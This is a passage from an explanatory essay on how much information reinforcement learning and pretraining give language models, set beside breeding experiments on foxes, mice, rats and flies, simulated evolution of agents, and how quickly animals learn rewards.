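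The totals are small by the standards of machine learning. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, which is less than the thousand example answers above contain. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

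Long attempts lower the rate further. Ord notes that two versions of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 and 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. For engineering tasks that take a skilled person more than an hour, he guesses that an attempt uses a million tokens, which lowers the rate to a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

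A low initial success rate further reduces the average information per attempt, but it is hard to say by how much. If every tenfold rise in the success rate took the same amount of computing, a model that began at one success in 100,000 would spend more than half its training at rates where an attempt supplies less than a tenth of a bit. That assumption is shaky, because the regular relationships researchers have found are between computing and prediction error, which has no simple relationship to success rate. Going from 90% to 99% may also take as much computing as everything before it.

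### How many bits a weight can store

A network keeps only some of the information it receives. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much it can keep by training networks on invented biographies whose information content they knew exactly. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun, all chosen at random. With 67,200 possible birth dates, a date takes about 16 bits, and the six attributes together take about 48 bits per person. The biographies also gave the city where the person worked, but this added no information because the employer determined it.

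The networks stored about 2 bits per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Storing each weight with 8 bits of precision instead of 16 made no difference, but using 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. Irrelevant text reduced capacity more than low precision did. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, networks that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages raised this to half.

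Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small networks on random strings, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising them. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the bits in a weight do not hold retrievable information. On real text, the networks memorised passages until they neared capacity, then began to replace memorised details with general patterns.

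The most recent measurement is lower again. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that could memorise a given set of random facts without error. They tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier researchers and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. Their main result is that the number of facts grows exponentially with the network's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. But most of the weights were in the table that holds those lists, and the table grew with the number of facts. The network that memorised their largest dataset, about 700,000 bits, had roughly 320,000 weights, 99% of them in the table. Counting all the weights, capacity was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight on the six largest datasets.

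Results vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for another family of small transformers trained on random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), however, treats 2 to 4 bits as the established range. All these measurements come from training on artificial data, mostly with small networks. A few bits per weight is a reasonable working estimate for large language models, but nobody has confirmed it at their scale.

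Even so, it casts doubt on the calculation Ord uses to check his figure of 3 bits per token. He assumes about 10¹² weights and 10¹³ training tokens for GPT-4. He counts about 30 bits of capacity per weight, roughly the full size of a 32-bit number, which gives 3 bits per token. At the measured 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token. Smaller models keep much less. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token.

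A token of text may supply 10,000 times as much information as a token in a 10,000-token reinforcement learning attempt. But if the network can retain only 0.002 bits per token of text, the gap in what it could retain is closer to a factor of 20. The true ratio could be larger, because the network doesn't retain everything it receives from reinforcement learning either.

### What 26 bytes can do

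Experiments with low-rank adapters show how little a network may need to store. An adapter is a small set of added weights that engineers train while leaving the original network unchanged. The smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights. Thinking Machines reasoned that this was ample for 320,000 bits of reward, and found that reinforcement learning with such an adapter did as well on mathematics as training the whole network. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters matched full training at first and then fell behind, the smallest soonest, as one would expect if they had run out of capacity.

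Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They changed each weight matrix *W* (a grid of weights) in a network to

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *vᵤPᵤ*)*V*ᵀ.

*U*, Σ and *V* come from the original matrix and represent its dominant patterns, and the *P* matrices contain fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*, each of which controls the strength of one fixed change. Many matrices in the network share the same *v*, and sharing it widely enough reduced the number of trained values to 13. At 16 bits each, these take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

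They applied this method to a 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The model trained on 7,500 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. It went through them three times, with four attempts at each problem on each pass, and earned a reward only if its final answer was exactly right. For each number of trained values, they tried seven learning rates (step sizes) and reported the best result, averaged over three runs. With 13 trained values, the model answered 91% of the test problems correctly after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised fine-tuning. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trained values to match reinforcement learning.

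The paper gives two baselines, so it is unclear how much the model improved. The text gives the model's score before training as 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table lists 76.0% for a 3-billion-weight model and 88.2% for the 7-billion-weight model, which rises to 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. If 88.2% is the right baseline, the gain on GSM8K is less than 4 points, and the supervised version did worse than the model without training. The table takes its baselines from another paper, so a difference in prompts or scoring may explain the discrepancy.

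Results on harder tests do not depend on this. In the same table, training 13 numbers on more difficult problems raised the 7-billion-weight model's average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training the whole network raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of that gain.

The 90,000 attempts on GSM8K could have supplied at most 90,000 bits, and they supplied fewer in practice because the model usually succeeded. The trained parameters could hold only 208 bits. Most of the rewards must have repeated what earlier rewards had established, or contained details the model did not need.

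The result was weaker for Llama models, which needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's developers may have included similar problems in its pretraining. If so, training the 13 numbers partly brought back something the model had already practised. The supervised runs used solutions that the model had not written, and training on its own solutions might give different results. All the experiments used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. The paper suggests that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

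### Why a few reward bits go a long way

Reinforcement learning has produced some of language models' largest recent gains in mathematics and programming, sometimes within a few hundred updates. It should have made almost no difference if ability rose in proportion to the number of bits received.

Part of the explanation is that the information in a reward concerns only the rewarded outcome. Suppose a model attempts a set of problems many times, sometimes writing out every step and sometimes opening with "Sure!". If writing out the steps leads to more correct answers, the updates repeatedly reinforce it. The opening word appears about equally often in successes and failures, so the updates for and against it largely cancel. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning does not filter out irrelevant details in this way. A model trained on a written solution has to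 reproduce its greeting, punctuation and choice of words along with the reasoning, and all of these use some of the network's capacity. The same applies to pretraining, where most of the information in a mathematical text has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

The other part is the pretrained model. Earlier reinforcement learning systems for video games started with random weights, so they had to learn from reward both how to interpret the screen and how to win, and they needed far more practice than a person. A pretrained language model can already read the problem, use the relevant mathematics and produce some correct solutions, so a small adjustment in the right direction can make correct solutions much more frequent. An untrained network could not learn English from reward, because learning English takes too many bits of information and the network would almost never earn a reward.

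Ord accepts that some bits are more valuable than others, since it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but not to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He expects the shortage of bits in reinforcement learning to make its effects narrow. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, but he thinks reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on the tasks that developers reward. If he is right, rewarding a model for solving mathematics problems would probably not give it a wide range of new preferences, though it could still strengthen an existing one.

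### Selecting a disposition or specifying a new one

The 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ take about 100 bits to write out, but someone who can multiply needs only the expression "2¹⁰⁰". Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues use the standard definition of this conditional description length:

*H*(*x* | θ) = length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given θ,

where *x* is whatever we want to describe and θ is, for example, a trained network. No procedure can calculate this exactly for every *x*, so they estimate it from the surprisal of *x*.

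The same reasoning applies to preferences. Suppose a pretrained network can already act on any of a million dispositions because its training data includes the work of people who had them. If all are equally likely at the start, choosing one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, even if describing it could fill a book, as a particular novelist's complete tastes might. Dispositions that are more likely at the start take fewer bits. One with an initial probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with an initial probability of one in a billion takes about 30.

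A new disposition has no such shortcut. Suppose a developer wants a model to favour one symbol in each of 1,000 pairs of meaningless symbols, with the favourites picked by coin toss. No existing taste matches the list, so the developer has to specify all 1,000 choices, which takes 1,000 bits and at least 1,000 success-or-failure rewards. That is 50 times as many bits as picking out the novelist takes, even though the disposition is easy to understand.

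Thinking Machines describes reward bits as selecting one member of a set of possible reward functions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues from experiments that reinforcement learning does little more than select when it improves reasoning. Adapters trained to imitate models that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched those models' accuracy on two mathematics tests, with only 0.27% to 0.49% as many weights as the original network. The changes were concentrated at a few tokens where the original network had been undecided. The small size of the adapters is weaker evidence of a short description than the 13-number result, since 0.3% of a 7-billion-weight network is still 21 million weights.

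Low bandwidth alone does not prove that reinforcement learning only selects. The 320,000 bits in the Thinking Machines run could specify the 1,000 coin tosses 320 times. Selection can also produce behaviour that the original model almost never shows. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so rewarding only complete successes supplies about 0.00002 bits per attempt. If the developer rewards each step separately, every reward supplies up to 1 bit, and making all 20 steps reliable could take as few as 20 bits. The model could already do each step, but the finished skill is new for practical purposes. A complicated preference could perhaps arise in the same way, from simple dispositions that the model already has.

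Twenty bits is enough to choose among a million dispositions only if each reward rules out half of those that remain. Often, different dispositions earn the same rewards. In the maze with red doors, even a million episodes would give no information about whether the agent should favour doors or redness. Which one it learns to favour then depends on its existing tendencies and on which disposition training reaches first.

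The bits a network gets from rewards or text often have nothing to do with preferences. Rewards for correct arithmetic provide little or no information about what a model should favour outside arithmetic, and a person comparing two answers may choose one because the other contains a factual mistake. Pretraining text contains a lot of information about what people want, but a network can store this as knowledge about people without adopting any of those preferences. No one has measured what share of a network's stored bits relates to its own preferences.

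## Selection experiments on animals and simulated agents

The theoretical limits on selection do not determine how quickly it changes what animals want in practice. Breeders have tested this by selecting parents for a single behaviour, and computer scientists have run similar experiments on simulated agents. The animal experiments show that selection can greatly strengthen or weaken a motivation within ten to fifty generations. It is much less clear whether selection created a new motivation in any of these experiments.

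### The breeder's equation

Geneticists predict the effect of one generation of selection with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is the gap between the average trait value of the chosen parents and that of the whole population. Heritability is the share of the variation in the trait between animals that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up. The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

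Suppose a breeder scores foxes for tameness from 0 to 10. The average is 3, and the foxes she breeds average 5, so the selection differential is 2. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, attributes to genes about 35% of the variation in how defensively farm foxes respond to people. If we use this figure as the heritability, the response to selection is 0.35 × 2 = 0.7, and the pups average 3.7. The rest of the parents' advantage came from upbringing and chance, which the pups do not inherit.

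The equation is only reliable for a generation or so at a time, because selection gradually uses up the variation it depends on. It also treats tameness as a number, and is the same whether a higher score means that a fox fears people less or that it likes them more.

### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk. He started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Starting when each pup was a month old, an experimenter regularly offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team bred only the tamest foxes, in later years 4–5% of males and about 20% of females. The team limited the foxes' contact with people and did not train them, so that any change would come from selection.

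By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and the team had to add a new top class, the "domesticated elite". Trut reports that 18% of pups were elite by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations.

This is fast, but slower than the breeder's equation predicts. If tameness follows a bell curve, breeding from the top 5% of males and 20% of females gives a selection differential of about 1.7 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.35, the average should rise by 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or 6 standard deviations in ten generations. The increase in elite pups from 18% to 35% corresponds to a rise of only about 0.5 standard deviations in ten generations, if the spread stayed the same. The comparison is rough, since selection may have been less strict at the time. The team also brought in foxes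 from commercial farms to prevent inbreeding, which would have diluted the gains.

The team bred another line of foxes for aggression. According to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*, they then swapped newborn pups between mothers, transplanted embryos and crossed the two lines. These experiments confirmed that genes contribute to both tame and aggressive behaviour.

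Selection for tameness seems to work partly by delaying the onset of fear. Ordinary farm fox pups first show fear at six weeks, while pups from the tame line show it at nine weeks or later. The tame pups also open their eyes and respond to sounds a day or two earlier, so they have longer to get used to people. The further selection for tameness had progressed, the later the foxes' stress hormones rose. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that by generation 15 these hormones had fallen to about half the level in wild foxes, while serotonin, a chemical messenger that affects temperament, had increased. More than a hundred genes differ in activity between the tame and aggressive lines in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

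These findings suggest that selection mainly weakened a fear that had kept foxes from bonding with people. A fox pup already bonds with its mother and littermates, and if fear sets in later, the same tendency can extend to a human who visits the cage. On this view, selection changed the strength and timing of existing motivations, and each pup learned during its own life that people were worth approaching. But reduced fear alone would not explain why tame pups snarl at one another as they compete for a person's attention. Selection may also have strengthened the desire for company, or made humans attractive in their own right. Raising tame-line pups without human contact could help to separate these possibilities.

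Red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, show a similar pattern. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment in which researchers selected these birds for reduced fear of humans. The birds became calmer, more tolerant of one another and less inclined to explore, but were as motivated as ever to perch and bathe in dust. The review concludes that domestication typically alters how readily an animal performs a behaviour without changing the basic behaviour.

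### Where the foxes came from

Dugatkin writes that the experiment began with effectively wild foxes. Trut, who has worked on it almost from the start, says the founders were already tamer than wild foxes because farmers had bred foxes in captivity since the beginning of the century.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the experiment's foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Breeders there had kept foxes since the late nineteenth century, and experts of the time associated docility with better breeding. A 1922 photograph shows a fur farmer holding a fox in his arms. In 1928 the same farmer supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. Geneticists examined DNA inherited through the mother in 24 foxes from the experiment, and all of it was of Canadian origin.

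Lord and colleagues conclude that the foxes changed rapidly because selection acted on genetic differences already in the population. They compare the foxes with nervous dogs, in which selection changed behaviour in only three generations because the founders already showed the trait. By contrast, when Belyaev tried to breed wild-caught river otters that were not used to people, few reproduced and he gave up.

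Trut disputes the criticism, although she told Science News, in *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, that under 10% of farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. That is enough variation for selection to act on. The dispute is mostly about floppy ears, patchy coats and other physical traits that Belyaev thought came with tameness. Lord and colleagues argue that many of these traits existed in Canada before the experiment, and that chance could have made them more common in such a small population. They accept that the tame foxes differ genetically in their social development.

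The foxes are therefore evidence of how fast selection can combine and spread existing alleles, but not of how long a preference takes to evolve from nothing. If the early fur farmers also favoured docile animals, even unintentionally, counting generations from 1959 leaves out decades of selection.

### Running, drinking and learning

The biologist Theodore Garland and his colleagues have bred mice for voluntary exercise since the 1990s. They gave each mouse a running wheel for six days and bred the mice in each family that ran the most on the last two days. To separate the effects of selection from chance, they kept four selected lines and four control lines, whereas Belyaev had a single tame line. After ten generations, the selected mice ran about 75% farther per day than the controls, mainly by running faster.

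Ordinary laboratory mice also run on wheels, so selection strengthened an existing tendency. Drugs that act on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, affect the selected mice differently from the controls, which suggests a change in motivation. But selection also changed their muscles and capacity for exercise. Distance depends on both how much a mouse wants to run and how well it can, so the 75% figure does not measure preference alone.

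Researchers at Indiana University bred one line of rats to prefer water containing 10% alcohol and another to prefer plain water. The alcohol-preferring rats drink more than 5 grams of pure alcohol per kilogram of body weight per day, while the others drink very little. In 2013, geneticists found that the alcohol-preferring rats carry a mutation that disables a receptor for glutamate, a chemical messenger in the brain. Blocking the same receptor in ordinary rats made them drink more alcohol. One mutation can therefore account for part of the difference, though other genes also contribute.

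Selection may have altered how rewarding rats find the effects of alcohol, which each rat has to discover by drinking it. The genes therefore do not need to contain a description of alcohol. The alcohol-preferring rats also drink unusually large amounts of sweet solutions, so selection may have changed their response to several rewards. A breeder who measured only alcohol consumption could mistake this broader change for a new taste specifically for alcohol.

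Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for their ability to learn a preference. They offered the flies orange and pineapple jelly to lay eggs on, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered both flavours without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour between generations, so an inherited preference for orange or pineapple gave no lasting advantage. Over 51 generations, the flies became much better at avoiding the flavour that had been bitter, and they also learned better with unfamiliar flavours. The flies already disliked quinine before the experiment, and selection improved their ability to learn from experience which flavour to avoid.

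All these animals lived in captivity with plenty of food and no predators, and the experimenters chose parents for a single behaviour. A wild fox that lost its fear of large animals might not live long enough to breed. The experiments show how quickly a preference can change when a breeder ignores almost everything else. In the wild, where many traits affect survival, selection on any one preference is usually weaker and may reverse from year to year.

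### Large changes from a few mutations

A population's history may also affect how fast it responds to selection. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated the evolution of small electronic circuits that had to compute a logical rule from four inputs. The rule stayed the same in some populations, while in others it changed every 20 generations to a different combination of the same simpler parts.

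After a few thousand generations, circuits from the changing environments could adapt to a familiar rule with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Circuits that had evolved under a constant rule needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations. The circuits from the changing environments contained what Parter and colleagues call genetic triggers, positions in the genome where one change switches a whole module from one function to another. These circuits also adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar parts, but they adapted to randomly chosen rules no faster than the others, and sometimes more slowly.

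One new mutation in such a population can have a large effect because earlier selection has already produced most of what that effect depends on, as with the mice given a receptor for a bitter substance. A mutation that alters a fox's fear of people could likewise depend on circuits for fear and attachment that took millions of years to evolve. The comparison is only suggestive, because the simulated circuits had no brains and did not learn.

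### Learning inside selection

Natural selection and learning interact because what an animal can learn affects which of its genes are useful. Suppose a bird survives because it can learn to open a new kind of nut. What it learns doesn't change the genes it passes on, but selection then favours alleles that make the skill easier to learn, and over many generations the bird's descendants may need little or no learning. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

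Computer scientists often describe such a process as two nested loops. The outer loop changes what each individual starts with, and the inner loop is what the individual learns in its lifetime. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives what the outer loop should favour if every failure in childhood carries some risk of death. The probability of surviving childhood is the product of the probabilities of surviving each attempt, so its logarithm is a sum:

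log fitness = Σ log (probability of surviving attempt *n*).

If an animal's chance of surviving each of five attempts rises from 90% to 95%, 98%, 99% and 99%, it has an 82% chance of surviving all five. An animal with a steady 97% chance on each attempt has an 86% chance of surviving all five, although it ends up less skilled. Early mistakes count as much as late ones, so selection favours good behaviour from birth as well as fast learning.

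Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the classic demonstration of the Baldwin effect in 1987. Each of 1,000 simulated animals had 20 connections, and only one of the roughly one million (2²⁰) possible settings helped the animal. An animal with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so selection could not favor partly correct settings. Hinton and Nowlan therefore allowed each gene to fix its connection correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it open. At the start, half the genes left their connections open, a quarter fixed them correctly and a quarter fixed them wrongly. Each animal could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections. The sooner it found the solution, the more offspring it had on average.

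An animal with ten correct connections and ten open ones has only 1,024 combinations to search, so it has about a 62% chance of finding the solution in 1,000 guesses. With 15 correct and five open, there are only 32 combinations, and it will find the solution much sooner. Learning therefore let selection favour partly correct genes. The wrong alleles soon disappeared, and correct ones spread. Many connections remained open, and each animal had to learn them afresh, because fixing them genetically gave little advantage once animals could learn the solution quickly.

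The simulation shows that the Baldwin effect can work, but how fast it works depends on a very artificial problem with one perfect solution that never changes. If the useful setting kept changing, fixed connections would become a handicap. The 20 connections also aren't preferences, because nothing in the simulation has a goal it could pursue by different means.

### Evolving a reward

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated agents with something closer to preferences. The agents lived in a world with plants, trees and predators, and each had two small neural networks. One network chose the agent's actions, and the other rated how good the agent's situation was. The agent's genes set the starting weights of the action network and fixed those of the rating network for life. When the rating went up, learning made the agent's recent action more likely in similar situations.

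Selection determined what the agents found good, and they learned how to get it. Nobody programmed them to value food, but agents whose ratings happened to rise near food learned to approach it and were more likely to have offspring. Populations with both selection and learning usually survived longer than those with only one. Ackley and Littman also described a long-lived population in which inherited behaviour became so good that selection no longer kept the ratings accurate. An innate reward can therefore decay if animals already behave well without it.

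Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked in 2009 which reward would serve such an agent best. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness depended only on how much of the time it was not hungry, but it could not eat while it was thirsty. They tested many reward functions by letting agents learn from each one for a lifetime and comparing the agents' fitness. The best reward functions took thirst into account as well as hunger.

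An agent with unlimited time could learn from hunger alone that it must drink before it can eat. With a limited lifetime, it does better if drinking is rewarding in itself. This is a reason to expect selection to produce proxies for reproductive success, even when it could in principle make an animal want reproductive success directly. A newborn animal has no time to learn by trial and error that eating sugar eventually helps it reproduce.

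Singh and colleagues compared a set of candidate rewards instead of simulating mutation, so their experiment does not show how many generations evolution would need to find a good one. In both studies, the programmers also decided what the agents could perceive. If an agent already has a signal for thirst, a few numbers are enough to make thirst unpleasant. A wild animal's genes have to build the signal as well, and a preference for something abstract, such as high status, may need far more machinery.

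### Building a large network from a small genome

An animal's genome has to contain the information for its innate behaviour, but the genome is small relative to the complexity of the brain. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that listing every connection in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, 100,000 to a million times as many as the genome can hold. The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain rather than a list of connections. By contrast, the genome of a worm with 302 neurons could store about 200 million bits, and its wiring diagram needs only about 90,000.

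Shuvaev and colleagues modelled these rules with a small "genomic" network that generates the weights of a larger one. Every neuron in the large network has a label made up of ones and zeros, loosely based on the molecules that growing nerve cells use to recognise one another. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Training alternates between the two networks:

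1. Gradient descent trains the large network on a task for a short time.
2. The small network learns to reproduce the large network's weights as closely as it can.
3. The small network generates a new set of weights, and the large network starts again from these.

A large network with 636,010 weights and biases recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy after ordinary training. A genomic network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a large network that scored 94% before any training of its own. When the genomic network had 613 parameters, the generated network still scored 79%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy at the start, compared with 89% for the fully trained network.

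The method worked even better on the video game BeamRider, where compressing a network of 3.3 million parameters by a factor of more than 3,500 hardly reduced its initial score. What this network learned is a little closer to a preference, because it estimates how valuable each action is. However, it learned these values from a score the programmers supplied, and the experiment did not test whether it would pursue the same outcome in a different game.

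Compression also changed which solutions the networks found. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run forwards as fast as possible. Without compression, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide along on its back. With compressed networks, it ran normally from the first episode, even though the compression was only 4.9-fold. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted faster, since they did not have to unlearn the tumbling. A small genome may favour simple behaviour that also works in new conditions.

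The benefits did not always carry over to other tasks. A network generated for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. On the colour photographs, the compressed network started with better performance but learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. The early layers of the photograph network, which detect simple visual features, did help in learning to read house numbers.

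Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent in both loops and passed what each large network had learned into the next generation's genome. They acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. Their results show that a short set of wiring rules can encode a complicated skill, but not whether natural selection could find those rules or how long that would take. The compression ratios come from networks that are tiny by current standards, and may be quite different for a large language model.

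### Selecting for fast learning

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, kept the evolutionary and learning loops separate. Each network in a population starts with inherited weights, trains briefly by gradient descent and then receives a fitness score for its performance. Its offspring inherit the weights it had before training, with small random changes, so selection can favour networks that learn well without passing on what they learned.

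The networks' main task was to learn facts, such as that a canary can fly. Their scores did not improve over 4,000 generations of evolution. But when Midler and Vazquez trained networks from different generations for longer, the weights that later generations had inherited helped them learn much faster. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes through the data on average to reach the required accuracy, while one from generation 4,000 needed 148.

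Evolving this advantage took around 40 million training passes, since each of the 4,000 generations had about 100 networks and each network trained for 100 passes. Evolution saved each later network about 1,450 passes, so it would take more than 27,000 such networks to save as many passes as evolution used. In a species, every descendant inherits the benefit, so the savings can add up over many lifetimes.

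The journal *eLife* published the study as a preprint with its reviews, and the editors judged the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that train a little, receive random changes and train again, to show how much of the effect comes from selection. The same reviewer found it implausible that a genome could pass on every weight, which the genomic bottleneck rules out for large brains. The other reviewer doubted that the method was new. Midler and Vazquez say that earlier models, including Hinton and Nowlan's, passed on learned weights, but the reviewer pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan's animals inherited open connections and had to learn the settings.

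The result may also depend heavily on how long each network trains. The networks had 100 passes per generation and eventually needed 148, so a slightly longer lifetime might have made the improvement visible much earlier. The reviewer suggested that selection had merely led the networks to give each item a distinct representation, which makes any set of facts about the items easier to learn. This would help learning in general without favouring any particular outcome. Selection also used the same task the networks later had to learn, whereas a wild animal inherits the results of selection on many tasks at once.

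## How quickly animals learn what to want

Breeders needed ten or more generations to change what foxes, mice and rats wanted. A single animal can start to seek or avoid something after one experience, but some laboratory tasks take it thousands of trials. The number of trials depends more on how far apart the rewards come and on what the animal is born prepared to learn than on how much there is to learn, which has little effect.

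### The reward prediction error

In symbols, the textbook rule for learned value is

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*).

*V* is the learned value of a cue, *r* is the reward and α is the learning rate. The difference *r* − *V* is known as the reward prediction error. Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of sugar water worth 1, the tone has no value at first, and α is 0.3. The first five trials go as follows:

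| Trial | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

If the sugar fails to arrive on the sixth trial, the error is −0.83 and the value drops to 0.58.

Each rewarded trial removes the same fraction, α, of the remaining error, so after *n* trials the value is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. It passes 0.9 on the first trial if α is 1, on the seventh if α is 0.3, and on the 114th if α is 0.02. The rule therefore fits almost any speed of learning, so a theory of how fast animals learn has to explain what sets α.

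### What dopamine signals

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues, who recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. As *Addiction as a disorder of belief* summarises the findings, these neurons fire when a reward arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead of the reward. If the experimenter then withholds the reward, their firing rate falls below normal. The responses to the reward match the errors in the example, which start at 1, shrink towards 0 and turn negative when the sugar is missing.

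Explaining the burst at the cue requires an extension of the rule, called temporal difference learning, which compares the animal's expectations from one moment to the next. A cue that signals sugar and arrives without warning is itself better than the animal expected. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) explains that, on this view, the value of the reward transfers to the cue, and this motivates the animal to approach the cue.

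Later experiments have complicated this account. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events followed which cues. If a burst of dopamine adds value to whatever came before it, the cues should have become attractive in themselves. They did not, although the rats learned what each cue predicted. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release also tracked rats' errors in predicting neutral cues, which had no connection with reward at the time.

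Some researchers keep the idea of prediction error but assume that the animal has a richer model of its surroundings. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, mice chose between two options in a task whose hidden state switched at random. Their dopamine release best fit models in which the mouse keeps updating the probability of each hidden state. Dopamine is clearly related to surprise, but it is less certain that it directly assigns value to cues.

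### One trial or ten thousand

The classic case of fast learning is taste aversion. In experiments from the 1950s onwards, the psychologist John Garcia let rats drink sweetened water and then made them ill with radiation or a drug. One such experience can be enough to make a rat avoid the taste, even if the illness begins an hour or more later. In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that were made ill later avoided the flavour, while those that received electric shocks avoided the light and noise. Rats evidently connect illness with tastes more readily than with lights or sounds.

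*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists several other associations that animals form this quickly. Rats and mice learn to fear a signal after one pairing with a shock, and a bee sticks out its tongue at a new odour after one pairing with sugar. These lessons are all simple. An animal that only has to decide whether to freeze or carry on learns at most 1 bit.

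Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether mice could learn something more complicated at a similar speed. They connected a cage to a dark labyrinth with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which supplied a drop of water no more than once every 90 seconds. Ten thirsty mice were free to explore the labyrinth for a night, without any training. All ten found the water within 2,000 seconds. At first they sometimes passed through hundreds of junctions before reaching it, but their wrong turns fell by almost two thirds with every ten rewards. Late in the night, about 75% of their trips from the entrance to the water had no wrong turns.

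The direct route passes six junctions with three ways out of each, so Rosenberg and colleagues put its complexity at 6 × log₂ 3, or 9.5 bits. They compare this with a standard laboratory task in which a mouse turns a small steering wheel left or right depending on where a light appears. That task has a complexity of only 1 bit, but after about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks, mice get only about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect performance. Per reward, the labyrinth mice learned thousands of times as much as mice in the steering wheel task.

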